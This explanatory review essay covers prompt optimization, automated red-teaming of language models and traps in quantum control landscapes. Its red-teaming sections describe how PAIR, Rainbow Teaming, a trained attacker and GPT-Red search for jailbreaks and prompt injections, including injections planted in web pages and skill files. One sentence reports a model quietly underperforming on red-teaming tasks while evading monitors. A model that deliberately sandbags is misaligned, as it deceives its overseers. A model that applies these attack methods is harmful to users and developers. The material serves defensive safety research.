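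One of the best Web of Lies prompts came from a mistake. Occasionally a puzzle doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer for a character is "unknown". Model-written feedback wrongly treated one such puzzle as having a definite answer, and the optimizer turned this into a forceful instruction never to accept "unknown" too early. The instruction raised the score because most "unknown" answers were wrong. Melcer and colleagues think optimizers usually help in similarly general ways, such as getting the model to reason step by step or keep within a length limit, and rarely pass on a lesson from a particular question.

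If criticism adds so little, a much simpler optimizer should do nearly as well. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built one along the lines of APE. It shows a model a few random solved examples, asks it to write a prompt, scores that prompt on a selection set of 15 to 50 questions and keeps the best prompt so far. It never shows the model a failed answer. On GEPA's six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the simple method and GEPA both averaged 61.1, up from 50.2 with the original prompts. The simple method averaged 1,761 rollouts per task, and GEPA averaged 3,936.

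The tie depends on Chen's decision to extend the simple method's search on HoVer, the fact-checking task, after it scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts. The extended search used 7,068 rollouts and reached 54.7. Without the extension, the method's six-task average would have been about 59.6. It would still have achieved about 86% of GEPA's gain with roughly a sixth of the rollouts, using fewer than 700 per task.

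GEPA still led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by almost 5 on one of the mathematics tasks. Giving the simple method six times as many rollouts reduced the HotpotQA gap to 1.3 points. These are single runs with unequal budgets, so small differences mean little. Scores can differ even more between laboratories. With its original prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3 on AIME-2025 in Chen's tests and 27.3 in those of Agrawal and colleagues, a larger difference than any optimizer in either paper produced on that task.

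### Dividing the trials between writing and testing

Measuring each prompt more precisely leaves fewer trials for new ones, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, give a formula for this trade-off. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, scores every prompt on the same s questions and writes k new prompts per round. With a budget of B trials, the number of rounds it can afford is

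T = (B − 16 − s) / (k × s), rounded down.

BudgetAPO spends 16 trials at the start measuring how much scores vary between questions, and s trials scoring the starting prompt, where s is the number of questions used to score each prompt. A budget of 250 trials with two new prompts per round allows 11 rounds at 10 questions per prompt, but only 4 at 25. On a difficult multiple-choice test in the study, a score based on 10 questions was typically off by about 15 percentage points, and one based on 25 by about 10. BudgetAPO uses its initial measurement to choose an s between 10 and 30, aiming for an error of about 10 points.

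Scoring every prompt on the same questions helps because prompts often fail on the same hard ones. Suppose two prompts have scores X and Y on a random question. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise without extra evaluations. When Liu and colleagues drew new questions every round instead, the average final score fell by 1.4 points.

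The main experiment tested six optimizers with 250 trials each, on seven tasks with five models. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5, OPRO 61.5 and GEPA 59.9, while the starting prompt scored 59.0. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs. It was set to score that prompt on up to 300 questions first, which used up the whole budget on most tasks. This is a serious practical problem, but it is little evidence of how well GEPA rewrites prompts. With 1,000 trials on one model, GEPA scored 71.9, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6 with 250.

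Adjusting the number of questions to each task seems to matter less than the averages suggest. When the team fixed it at 20, the average for one model fell by 1.8 points, but most of the drop came from HotpotQA, where the score fell by 8.2. BudgetAPO had chosen the minimum of 10 questions in all its HotpotQA runs with that model. This gave it 11 rounds of rewriting instead of the 5 that 20 questions would have allowed, so its better score probably came from the extra rounds rather than from more precise measurement.

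Zhou and Cheng's optimizer builds a pool of 100 prompts before fully testing any of them. A new prompt enters the pool if it beats its parent on three questions, and any prompt in the pool can become a parent without further testing. Once the pool is full, the optimizer picks 20 prompts to score on the whole selection set, usually 300 questions. In their comparison, GEPA had a budget of 30 such full tests.

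With Qwen3.5-9B, the starting prompt averaged 41.4 over five tasks and GEPA's prompts 43.0. The new method averaged 45.2 when it picked the 20 prompts at random and 45.7 when a small neural network helped pick them. With a Llama model, the corresponding scores were 19.4, 21.3, 22.0 and 22.8. Each way of picking scored higher in five of the ten comparisons. The total budgets weren't equal, because building the pool also takes trials. In a separate timing comparison with 20 full tests for each method, the new method was faster in eight of ten cases.

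Both papers got better results by testing each prompt less and writing more new ones. This works only up to a point, because the best of many roughly measured prompts may have come out on top by chance, and its score on the selection set will then be too high.

### When a search is not worth starting

Even a well-planned search is wasted if no prompt would do much better than the current one. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimizer, including GEPA, mainly on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. None produced a statistically significant gain on that model. On a financial analysis task, for example, GEPA raised the score by 0.0024, while repeated tests of the same prompt varied by about 0.007.

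Yang and Li attribute failures like these to cases where the model lacked nothing, or lacked something a prompt couldn't supply. The model solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME competition, so there was no room for improvement. On a set of very hard expert questions, it lacked the knowledge, and six methods each got 2 or 3 of 30 right, even though GEPA had filled its prompt with rules about chemistry and physics. When the team cut the model's answers off after 150 tokens (roughly 100 words), every method scored near the bottom. They conclude that prompt optimization can fix misunderstandings about the task or the format of the answer, but can't supply missing knowledge or make room for a longer answer.

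The explanation is sensible, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. Most of the searches used only 5 questions for feedback and 8 for selection. Each selection question was therefore worth 12.5 percentage points, and the searches could easily have missed a moderate gain. The strongest null result is on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where GEPA tried 28 times without finding a rewrite worth keeping and the final comparison used 190 questions.

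The same paper also reports a large gain on a stronger model. On the financial task, GEPA raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-6 from 0.70 to 0.84. About a quarter of the increase came from instructions that copied the scoring rules, and the rest from clearer instructions for the analysis. Other studies of capable models found gains on some tasks and none on others:

| Study | Model | Task | Score with the starting prompt | Score after GEPA |
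|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA, with the model writing searches | 42.3 | 62.3 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA, with the articles supplied | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Yang and Li | qwen3.8-flash | GPQA-Diamond | 87.3 | No rewrite accepted |
| Yang and Li | gpt-6 | Financial analysis | 70.4 | 84.4 |
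| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software tasks) | 35.6 | 42.2 |

In the last row, *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also let an AI agent plan its own search and reached 53.3. GPT-5 was failing almost two thirds of the tasks at the start, so the score had plenty of room to rise.

The two HotpotQA results seem to conflict because they come from different tasks. Agrawal and colleagues asked the model to find the relevant articles, so a good prompt could improve its searches. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the answer. A one-line prompt was enough there, and a carefully written human prompt scored about 2 points lower.

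Their mathematics gains came instead, at least partly, from presenting answers correctly, which is useful if another program has to read them but doesn't make the mathematics better. They also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 85.2 to 90.8. GEPA's prompt for that model included instructions to write only the final answer after reasoning, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in the form the scoring program expected.

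A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether prompt optimization will help it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 searches on chess puzzles with eight models. Four models had at least one significant gain. The four that had none included both the old GPT-4o mini and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. With about 18 searches per model, one significant gain is a lenient criterion.

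The starting prompt matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues started every search from "You are a helpful assistant", which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Giummarra and colleagues used one-line prompts for their main tests because neither of their optimizers had improved on a hand-tuned prompt in a pilot. GEPA beat the one-line mathematics prompt by 5.6 points on DeepSeek and 7.6 on Qwen, but it beat a mathematics prompt they had written by hand by only 3.6 points on both models. Anyone who already has a careful prompt can expect a gain closer to 3.6 points, or none.

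A failed search can also lower the task score. In the same study, SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions, lowered HotpotQA scores by 6.2 points on DeepSeek and 3.2 on Qwen, though its edits had improved scores on the selection set. Reading a few dozen wrong answers first costs much less than running a search. If most of the errors come from missing facts or answers cut short, a better prompt is unlikely to help. A search is more likely to help when the model keeps misreading the task or using the wrong format.

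## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

A closed loop can also search for inputs that make a model fail, using a yield that rises when the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the usual reason for such a search, which is to find and patch weaknesses before somebody exploits them.

Researchers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests for which a judge counts at least one attempt as a success. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the rate.

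### Revising one input after each reply

The simplest design sets one language model to attack another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version, PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its training taught it to refuse. PAIR looks for one in four steps:

1. An attacker model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to make the target model fulfill it.
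2. The target replies.
3. A judge scores the reply 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 0, the attacker rereads its earlier prompts with their replies and scores, and writes a new prompt.

The loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones, much as each laser pulse hits fresh molecules.

In PAIR, every prompt scores 0 until one succeeds, so the scores can't show which failed prompt came closest. All the guidance comes from the wording of the replies. PAIR therefore relies on written feedback even more than GEPA, which also uses a task score.

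Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations of up to three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. They found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. GCG, an attack that needs access to the model's parameters, succeeded on 56% against Vicuna, using about 256,000 queries per request.

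PAIR's average number of queries per success leaves out the requests that failed, so a lower average doesn't mean a model is easier to attack. The average was about 24 for GPT-4 and 14 for an early Claude model, but PAIR succeeded with only 3% of the requests on the Claude model.

These models are long out of date. A more lasting drawback for developers is that PAIR is designed to stop at the first success. Someone has to write each harmful request, and the search then returns at most one way of getting it past the model.

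### Keeping the best find in every cell

A developer needs a variety of failing inputs, because a single repair may fix a hundred versions of the same trick. Quality-diversity search looks for variety as well as quality. MAP-Elites, a widely used form that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid of categories and keeps the best one in each cell.

Let f(x) be the score of candidate x, and d(x) the cell it belongs to. Ordinary optimization looks for the single x with the highest f(x). MAP-Elites solves a separate problem for every cell z:

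maximize f(x) subject to d(x) = z

*RainbowPlus* (2025) describes the algorithm. The program picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, scores the result and finds the cell it belongs to. The new candidate fills that cell if it is empty, or replaces the candidate already there if that one scored lower.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their main grid has ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. A smaller, invented grid is enough to show how the search works. Each number is how many of ten replies to the cell's prompt were unsafe:

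| Topic | Role play | False authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Violence | 1 | 2 |

A search for a single maximum would keep rewriting the fraud prompt until it scored 10, which would give the developer an excellent example of only one weakness.

Suppose the grid search draws the same fraud prompt and rewrites it to be about privacy, and the new prompt scores 4. A search for the highest score would throw it away, because 4 is less than 6. In the grid, it only has to beat the 0 in its own cell. The program later draws this privacy prompt and rewrites it to use false authority, and the result scores 7:

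| Topic | Role play | False authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 7 |
| Violence | 1 | 2 |

The highest-scoring prompt in the grid now descends from one that simple hill climbing would have discarded. If the developer trains the model to resist role play, the fraud prompt will stop working, but the grid will still hold a prompt that exposes a serious privacy weakness to work on next. GEPA also keeps prompts that are best at different things, but it does so to return one good prompt, whereas red-teaming returns the whole grid.

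Rainbow Teaming changes the original algorithm in several ways. It chooses the cell first, favoring cells whose prompts are still weak, and has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit that cell. It discards rewrites that are too similar to their parent prompts. A judge then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the cell's current one, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

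After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B, and about as many did from Llama 3 8B. The share was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Fewer prompts succeeded when the program wrote each one from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells, so prompts found in one category help the search in others.

The team also compared the method with PAIR on a shared set of 100 harmful requests, using the same language model to write the prompts. Rainbow Teaming succeeded with 41 requests and PAIR with 11. A different judge counted only 7 and 1, so it is clearer that Rainbow Teaming did better than by how much.

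A high success rate can hide a lack of variety, which makes a collection of prompts less useful. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the program began copying its best prompts into many cells. A standard measure of overlapping phrases rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

Even a full grid covers only the categories its designers wrote down. A kind of failure that nobody thought of has no cell, not even an empty one to show the developer that the search found nothing there.

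### A repair changes the landscape

A laser search can keep working on the same landscape, but red-teaming leads to repairs, and each repair changes the model's parameters, θ (theta). The yield of an input u is therefore J(u, θ). The input with the highest yield may score almost nothing after training changes θ, and a different input will then have the highest yield. As long as the developer keeps repairing what the search finds, the search has no fixed best attack to converge to.

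Samvelyan and colleagues measured this effect with 1,500 prompts collected from 15 searches against Llama 2 7B. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts and tested it on the other 300. The share of test prompts that drew unsafe replies fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so the improvement did not come from a broad loss of ability.

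They then ran a new search against the repaired model. After 2,000 rounds, 39% of the search's prompts succeeded, down from 92% but still 130 times the model's failure rate on the held-out prompts. That rate was misleading because the held-out prompts came from searches against the model before its repair, while a real attacker would search against the repaired model.

Coverage, the number of different weaknesses a search exposes, matters more to a developer than the top score. The top-scoring prompt is usually the first one a repair blocks, but each weakness the search exposed can go into the next round of training.

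Different models also have different landscapes. Prompts developed on Mistral 7B worked on that model 96% of the time but on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Of the prompts developed on Llama 2, 64% worked on Mistral. A search run only on a weak model can therefore find prompts that fail on stronger ones.

### Training one attacker for many goals

PAIR and Rainbow Teaming use existing language models as attackers without training them further. Reinforcement learning can instead change the attacker's parameters, so that experience from one search carries over to the next. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained the small model Qwen3-8B to pursue any attack goal that a user describes in words.

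For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, possible disguises for the request and a checklist for recognizing success. The attacker used the examples and disguises to write its attacks, and a judge applied the checklist to the target's replies. In the best-performing setup, a successful attack earned 1 point, a failed one earned 0, and output the program couldn't read incurred a 0.2-point penalty.

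Training raised the attacker model's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the goals it trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on unfamiliar goals. Most of what it learned therefore seems to have been specific to the training goals.

The fall from 85% to 29.4% exaggerates how much skill the attacker lost on unfamiliar goals, because it comes partly from a change in how success was measured. A language model with the checklist scored attacks on familiar goals, while detectors from garak, a free testing tool, scored attacks on unfamiliar ones. These detectors match fixed patterns and can miss a success that takes another form. On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the examples no longer matched what the detector was built to find.

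Another version, trained with Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals, roughly doubling the gain. The team had picked its main version by its performance on familiar goals, and so missed the version that did better on unfamiliar ones. Success on some unfamiliar goals also peaked before the end of training, which suggests overfitting. The trained model's successful attacks were slightly less diverse on average than the untrained model's.

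For a developer looking for weaknesses nobody has listed, the 8.5 or 17 points gained on unfamiliar goals are a much better guide than the 85%.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, mainly to find prompt injections. These are instructions planted in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its task. The training, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

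GPT-Red, the attacker, and several defenders train against each other through self-play. Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, a harmful goal for GPT-Red and one place where an outsider could plant text. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender, read the results and revise before submitting a final attack. Checks reject any attack that an outsider could not have carried out. The program then inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. Reinforcement learning updates both models, rewarding GPT-Red for achieving the harmful goal and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

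This puts one loop inside another. Within each round, the attacker revises an input as PAIR does, and training across rounds makes it better at revising. Even with an untrained attacker, revising drafts in sequence produced more successes in one test than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was largest with many queries.

In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. The success rate alone can't show which side is improving, because a stronger defender and a weaker attacker both lower it. Wallace and colleagues therefore matched saved versions from different stages against one another, and found that later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender.

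With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so the team used many defenders with different strengths. When an early attacker trained against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the other eight, so it had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. Rainbow Teaming's variety comes from a grid that people design, while at least some of GPT-Red's comes from having different opponents.

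OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the system with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. Some of GPT-Red's advantage therefore comes from this feedback loop and some from its training. On ten other tasks about stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

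The comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red can replace human testers. The competition supplied the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker had helped to train several previous models. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each newer model. How low it is for GPT-5.6 depends on which attacks are in the test:

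| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task held out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The human attacks predate GPT-5.6, so they weren't developed against it. The 0.05% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying would succeed more often. The test in the last row is deliberately hard, and some of its failures are scoring errors, but it is the best evidence of how well the repairs work on problems unlike those in training. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might well find more failures.

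Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A low success rate for GPT-Red in these areas would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### What an empty search certifies

Sometimes a search finds nothing at all. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested agents that operate a web browser for a user. Saban wrote attack templates by hand, many of them following descriptions in earlier papers, and planted them in test websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted them in all 140 multi-step trials. (This leaves out a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment.)

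Saban calculates with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 2.60%, assuming the trials are independent. That limit applies only to attacks and tasks like those tested. Many of the earlier papers had used optimization to find the exact wording of their attacks and never released that wording, so a handwritten approximation could fail where the original would have worked.

Saban then tried an automated search, which cost about $10. It added random strings to five of the templates on two tasks, with up to five attempts per combination for each model. All 100 attempts failed.

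An attempt scored 1 if the agent obeyed the planted instruction and 0 if it didn't, and the algorithm kept a new string only if the score improved. No attempt scored above 0, so the search had no result to learn from. It amounted to random guessing and was hardly a closed loop in practice. PAIR's successful searches against GPT-4 had needed 24 queries on average, even though they could learn from the target's replies.

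Saban calls the result a ceiling for attacks within this budget, but acknowledges that it doesn't apply to trained attackers, attackers with access to the parameters, or anyone with many more than five attempts. In Anthropic's own tests of Sonnet 4.6, which allowed repeated attempts, attacks succeeded in 1.29% of browser scenarios, compared with 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5.

A search can also find no failures because the searcher did poorly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on those tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

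The same two models that had resisted the handwritten attacks in those 140 browser trials did much worse when Saban planted other handwritten attacks in skill files, the instruction documents that a coding agent loads before starting work. The most effective method succeeded in 79 of 100 trials on GPT-5.4 and in all 40 on Sonnet 4.6. The other two methods failed in all 80 of their trials on Sonnet, so an audit that tried only those two would again have reported no successes.

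## Judging whether the search can reach its target

A search that stops improving may have found the best input, or it may be stuck at a worse one. The measurements look the same in both cases, because they cover only the inputs already tried. Physicists have argued since 2004 about how often searches for laser pulses get stuck, and part of the theory in that debate depends on properties that prompts don't have.

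### Peaks, passes and traps

A stationary point of a landscape is an input where a tiny change in any direction leaves the yield almost the same. The top of every peak is a stationary point. Any peak lower than the highest is a trap, because every small change from its top reduces the yield. A saddle is also a stationary point, but like a mountain pass, it has higher ground in some directions and lower ground in others. A climbing search can leave a saddle once it tries an uphill direction, although the gentle slopes nearby slow it down.

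The simplest quantum example is an atom with two energy levels and a laser tuned to the gap between them. The probability that the atom ends in the upper level is

P = sin²(θ/2)

where θ (theta) grows with the strength and length of the pulse. The slope of this curve is ½ sin θ, which is zero whenever θ is a multiple of π. At π, 3π and 5π the yield is 1, and at 0, 2π and 4π it is 0. All the peaks have the same height, so a search that reaches the top of any of them has found the best possible yield.

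Now suppose the laser is too weak to push θ beyond 2π/3. The best available yield is then sin²(π/3) = 0.75. The curve is still rising at that point, so a stronger laser or a longer pulse will increase the yield. A better algorithm won't, because the limit is in the laser and not in the search.

The formula for P has no traps, but the equipment can create a real one if θ reverses direction as the control is turned. Suppose a dial first raises θ from zero to 2π/3, then lowers it to π/2, and finally raises it to π. The yield goes up to 0.75, down to 0.5, and up to 1. A search that starts at zero and only climbs will stop at 0.75, although 1 is within reach.

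### Why quantum landscapes might have no traps

Rabitz and two co-workers argued in 2004 that the landscapes of controllable quantum systems have no traps. However complicated a pulse u is, it affects an isolated quantum system only through the final evolution, V(u), the rule that turns each possible starting state into a final state. The yield J(u) is therefore some function F of V(u), and the chain rule of calculus gives

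dJ/du = dF/dV × dV/du

The first factor describes how the yield responds to the evolution, as the formula for P does in the two-level example. The second factor, like the dial, describes how the evolution responds to the pulse.

Suppose small changes in the pulse can move the final evolution V in every direction. If F slopes upward in some direction, some change in the pulse moves V that way and raises the yield. So a pulse can be a stationary point of J only if the evolution it produces is a stationary point of F.

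The rest of the argument is a theorem that, if every evolution is possible, each stationary point of F is a global maximum, a global minimum or a saddle. For example, suppose an atom has three levels, and the yield is 0.5 if it ends in its starting level, 1 in the target level and 0 in the third level. Rotating its state from the starting level by a small angle φ (phi) toward the target gives a yield of 0.5 + 0.5 sin²φ, and rotating it toward the third level gives 0.5 − 0.5 sin²φ. Leaving the atom in its starting level is therefore a saddle, from which the yield can still increase.

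Russell and Rabitz list three assumptions behind the conclusion that a landscape has no traps:

1. The system is controllable, meaning that some pulse can produce any final evolution.
2. The system is locally steerable, meaning that from any pulse short of the best, some small change moves the evolution uphill.
3. The pulse is unrestricted in strength, shape and length.

The awkward dial breaks the assumption of local steerability, and the weak laser breaks the assumption of unrestricted pulses.

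### A trap at zero field

Pechen and Tannor (2011), in *Are there traps in quantum control landscapes?*, showed that local steerability can fail in a common situation, when light can't move an atom directly between two particular levels. In the three-level example, suppose the only route from the starting level to the target goes through the third level, which is worth 0. With no light, the yield is 0.5. A weak pulse might put 1% of the atoms in the third level and only 0.01% in the target, since getting there takes two unlikely steps. The yield then falls to about 0.495. A strong pulse can take every atom to the target, so the system is controllable, but when a search starts near zero and turns the light up, the yield initially falls.

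Pechen and Tannor proved only that zero field is a second-order trap, meaning that no direction leads up, judging by the landscape's slope and curvature alone. Some carefully shaped weak pulses do raise the yield, because they leave almost nothing in the third level. But their gain scales with the fourth power of the field's strength, so halving the strength divides the gain by 16. Pechen and Tannor argue that a local search would have practically as much trouble with such a point as with a true trap.

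In *Comment on "Are There Traps in Quantum Control Landscapes?"*, Rabitz, Ho and colleagues (2011) replied that the theory had excluded such points since at least 2007 and assumed only that they were rare. They also ran several thousand simulated searches on the systems Pechen and Tannor had proposed. In the three-level system, zero field affected whether a search succeeded only when the team deliberately started the search very close to it.

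This is good evidence that a search is unlikely to run into this trap by accident, but controllable systems can still have points where local steerability fails. In *Theory of quantum control landscapes* (2017), the physicist Dmitry Zhdanov, a critic of the theory, describes how its central claim weakened over the years from a proof that controllable systems have no traps to a belief that they almost never have them, provided the experimenter has enough control.

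Simulations of more ordinary systems support the weaker claim. Moore and Rabitz (2010), in *Exploring Quantum Control Landscapes*, ran nearly 5,000 searches on model systems with 5 to 100 energy levels, and every search reached a yield of at least 99.9%. They used an algorithm that only moves to higher yields, because a genetic algorithm may step over a trap without revealing it. The number of steps generally didn't grow with the number of levels, although it could if the first pulse was too strong or if adding levels put the target farther from the start. They took care to leave the pulses unrestricted, which no laboratory can do.

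The mathematical results are much narrower. According to *Phenomenon of a stronger trapping behaviour in Λ-type quantum systems with symmetry* (2024), physicists have rigorously ruled out traps only for two-level systems, and have constructed larger systems with traps of arbitrarily high order. The higher a trap's order, the harder it is to detect any improvement from a weak pulse. Near a fifth-order trap, any gain scales with at least the sixth power of the pulse's strength, so halving the strength divides the gain by at least 64.

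Pechen and Volkov (2026), in *Diverse Efficiency of Observable Optimization for Four-Level Quantum Systems with Higher-Order Traps*, studied two systems with fifth-order traps at zero field. In one, the levels form a chain, and the atom needs three steps to reach the target. In the other, two routes of two steps each lead to the target, but interference cancels them, so under a weak pulse the atom again needs three steps.

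Despite this similarity, the success rate rose sharply to 100% in the system with canceling routes once searches started far enough from zero field, but rose much more slowly and by less in the chain. The order of a trap is therefore a poor guide to how many searches will get stuck in it. Pechen and Volkov suspect that the difference comes from the set of pulses for which the curvature is zero, but they haven't proved it.

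### The "almost always" proof

Russell, Rabitz and Wu (2016), in *Quantum Control Landscapes are Almost Always Trap Free*, tried to prove that traps are exceptional. They began with an imaginary experimenter who can adjust every force on the system separately at every moment, and so can steer the final evolution in any direction with small changes. They then froze the adjustments one at a time until only those of a real experiment remained. According to their proof, each freeze creates traps only if the frozen value belongs to a null set, which a randomly chosen value has zero probability of being in. They also looked for the troublesome points in 100 random four-level systems and found none.

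Zhdanov (2018), in *Comment on "Control landscapes are almost always trap free"*, identified two mistakes in the proof. The more serious one concerns the null sets, and a simplified version of his counterexample makes it easy to see. Consider the landscape

f(x, y) = x³ − x + y

If x and y can both change, increasing y always increases f, so there are no traps. Once y is fixed at any value, f has a small peak at x ≈ −0.58 but climbs much higher when x is large, so the peak is a trap. For any given height, only one fixed value of y puts the trap at exactly that height. The theorem Russell and colleagues used guarantees only that such values of y are rare at each height. Across all heights, they include every possible value of y.

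Zhdanov's other objection concerns the limits of the allowed range. If a setting is already at its maximum, the search can only turn it down and so may have no way to move uphill. He gives a two-level example in which setting every control to its maximum produces a trap.

Russell and colleagues published a rebuttal, which Zhdanov rejects. Anyone can check the counterexample, x³ − x + y, which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. But this function isn't a quantum system, so it isn't evidence that traps are common in such systems. The "almost always" claim may be true, but it remains a conjecture.

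Even a correct proof of this kind might have had little relevance to real atoms. An atom's symmetry can make the direct coupling between two levels exactly zero, as Pechen and Tannor's example requires, even though a randomly chosen coupling would almost never be zero. Russell and colleagues answer that small disturbances missing from the model would very likely remove such a trap. They may be right, but a tiny disturbance creates only a tiny slope, which a search with noisy measurements could easily miss.

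### How limits on the pulse create traps

Both sides agree that restricting the pulse can create traps. Moore and Rabitz (2011), in *Exploring Constrained Quantum Control Landscapes*, simulated pulses with a fixed energy and a limited number of adjustable phases. Theory suggested that a search needs at least 2N − 2 adjustable settings to reach a high yield reliably in a system with N levels (18 for 10 levels). Some searches got stuck when the pulse had too few phases or was too weak.

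Their simulations also show that traps form as the pulse energy falls. When the pulse has plenty of energy, the best pulses make up a connected ridge, and the search can move along it without losing yield. With less energy, the ridge shrinks to separate points. With still less, those points drop below the maximum yield and become traps.

Time limits can have the same effect. *Topological Phase Transitions in a Constrained Two-Qubit Quantum Control Landscape* (2024) simulated searches for a pulse to control two qubits, the two-level systems used in quantum computers. For one pulse length, the two best pulses had an error of about 0.01, and a third pulse, with an error of about 0.06, was a trap. Fewer than one search in ten got stuck there. With a somewhat longer pulse, the same solution became one of the best.

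Laboratory searches always have limits like these. A shaper with 100 adjustable phases meets the 2N − 2 rule only for systems with at most 51 levels, and a large molecule may have far more. However, the rule concerns near-perfect yields. Moore and Rabitz note that some experiments have achieved good yields with fewer than about ten well-chosen settings.

An experimenter whose search has stalled can restart it from several very different pulses. If the runs all stop at about the same yield, a shared limit is the likely cause. If they stop at clearly different yields, some of them are probably stuck. The experimenter can also allow a longer pulse or more settings, which should raise the yield if the limit was responsible. In the ultracold rubidium experiment, two successive runs reached similar yields with different pulses, so there is no sign that either was stuck at a poor local optimum.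 However, these runs can't show how much better a less restricted pulse would have done.

### Chemistry, evolution and the free lunch

Russell and Rabitz suggest that the same theory could explain why searches succeed in many other sciences. Their three assumptions can be stated for any system whose rate of change depends on its current state and some control. They argue that traps are absent from almost all linear systems, in which the effects of separate controls add up. They have no general proof that nonlinear systems are locally steerable, and they call the claim a conjecture. They also suggest that complexity may help, because more adjustable variables give a search more ways to improve its result.

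Their evidence is mostly that searches work. Chemists, especially those who use robots, often find good reaction conditions or materials after testing a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In biology, Russell and Rabitz cite experiments in which researchers make a small genetic change in short-lived organisms, such as fruit flies, and then let the population evolve. Fitness often returns to its old level, but with a different set of genes. Russell and Rabitz also argue that complex life could hardly have evolved in a few billion years if traps were everywhere.

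They call this favorable pattern a "free lunch", after the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible landscape. Suppose three prompts, A, B and C, can each be good or bad, which makes eight possible landscapes. If a test shows that A is good, four landscapes remain. B is good in two of them and C is good in two, so the test doesn't help in choosing which to try next. A search can do better than chance only if real landscapes have structure that most possible ones lack.

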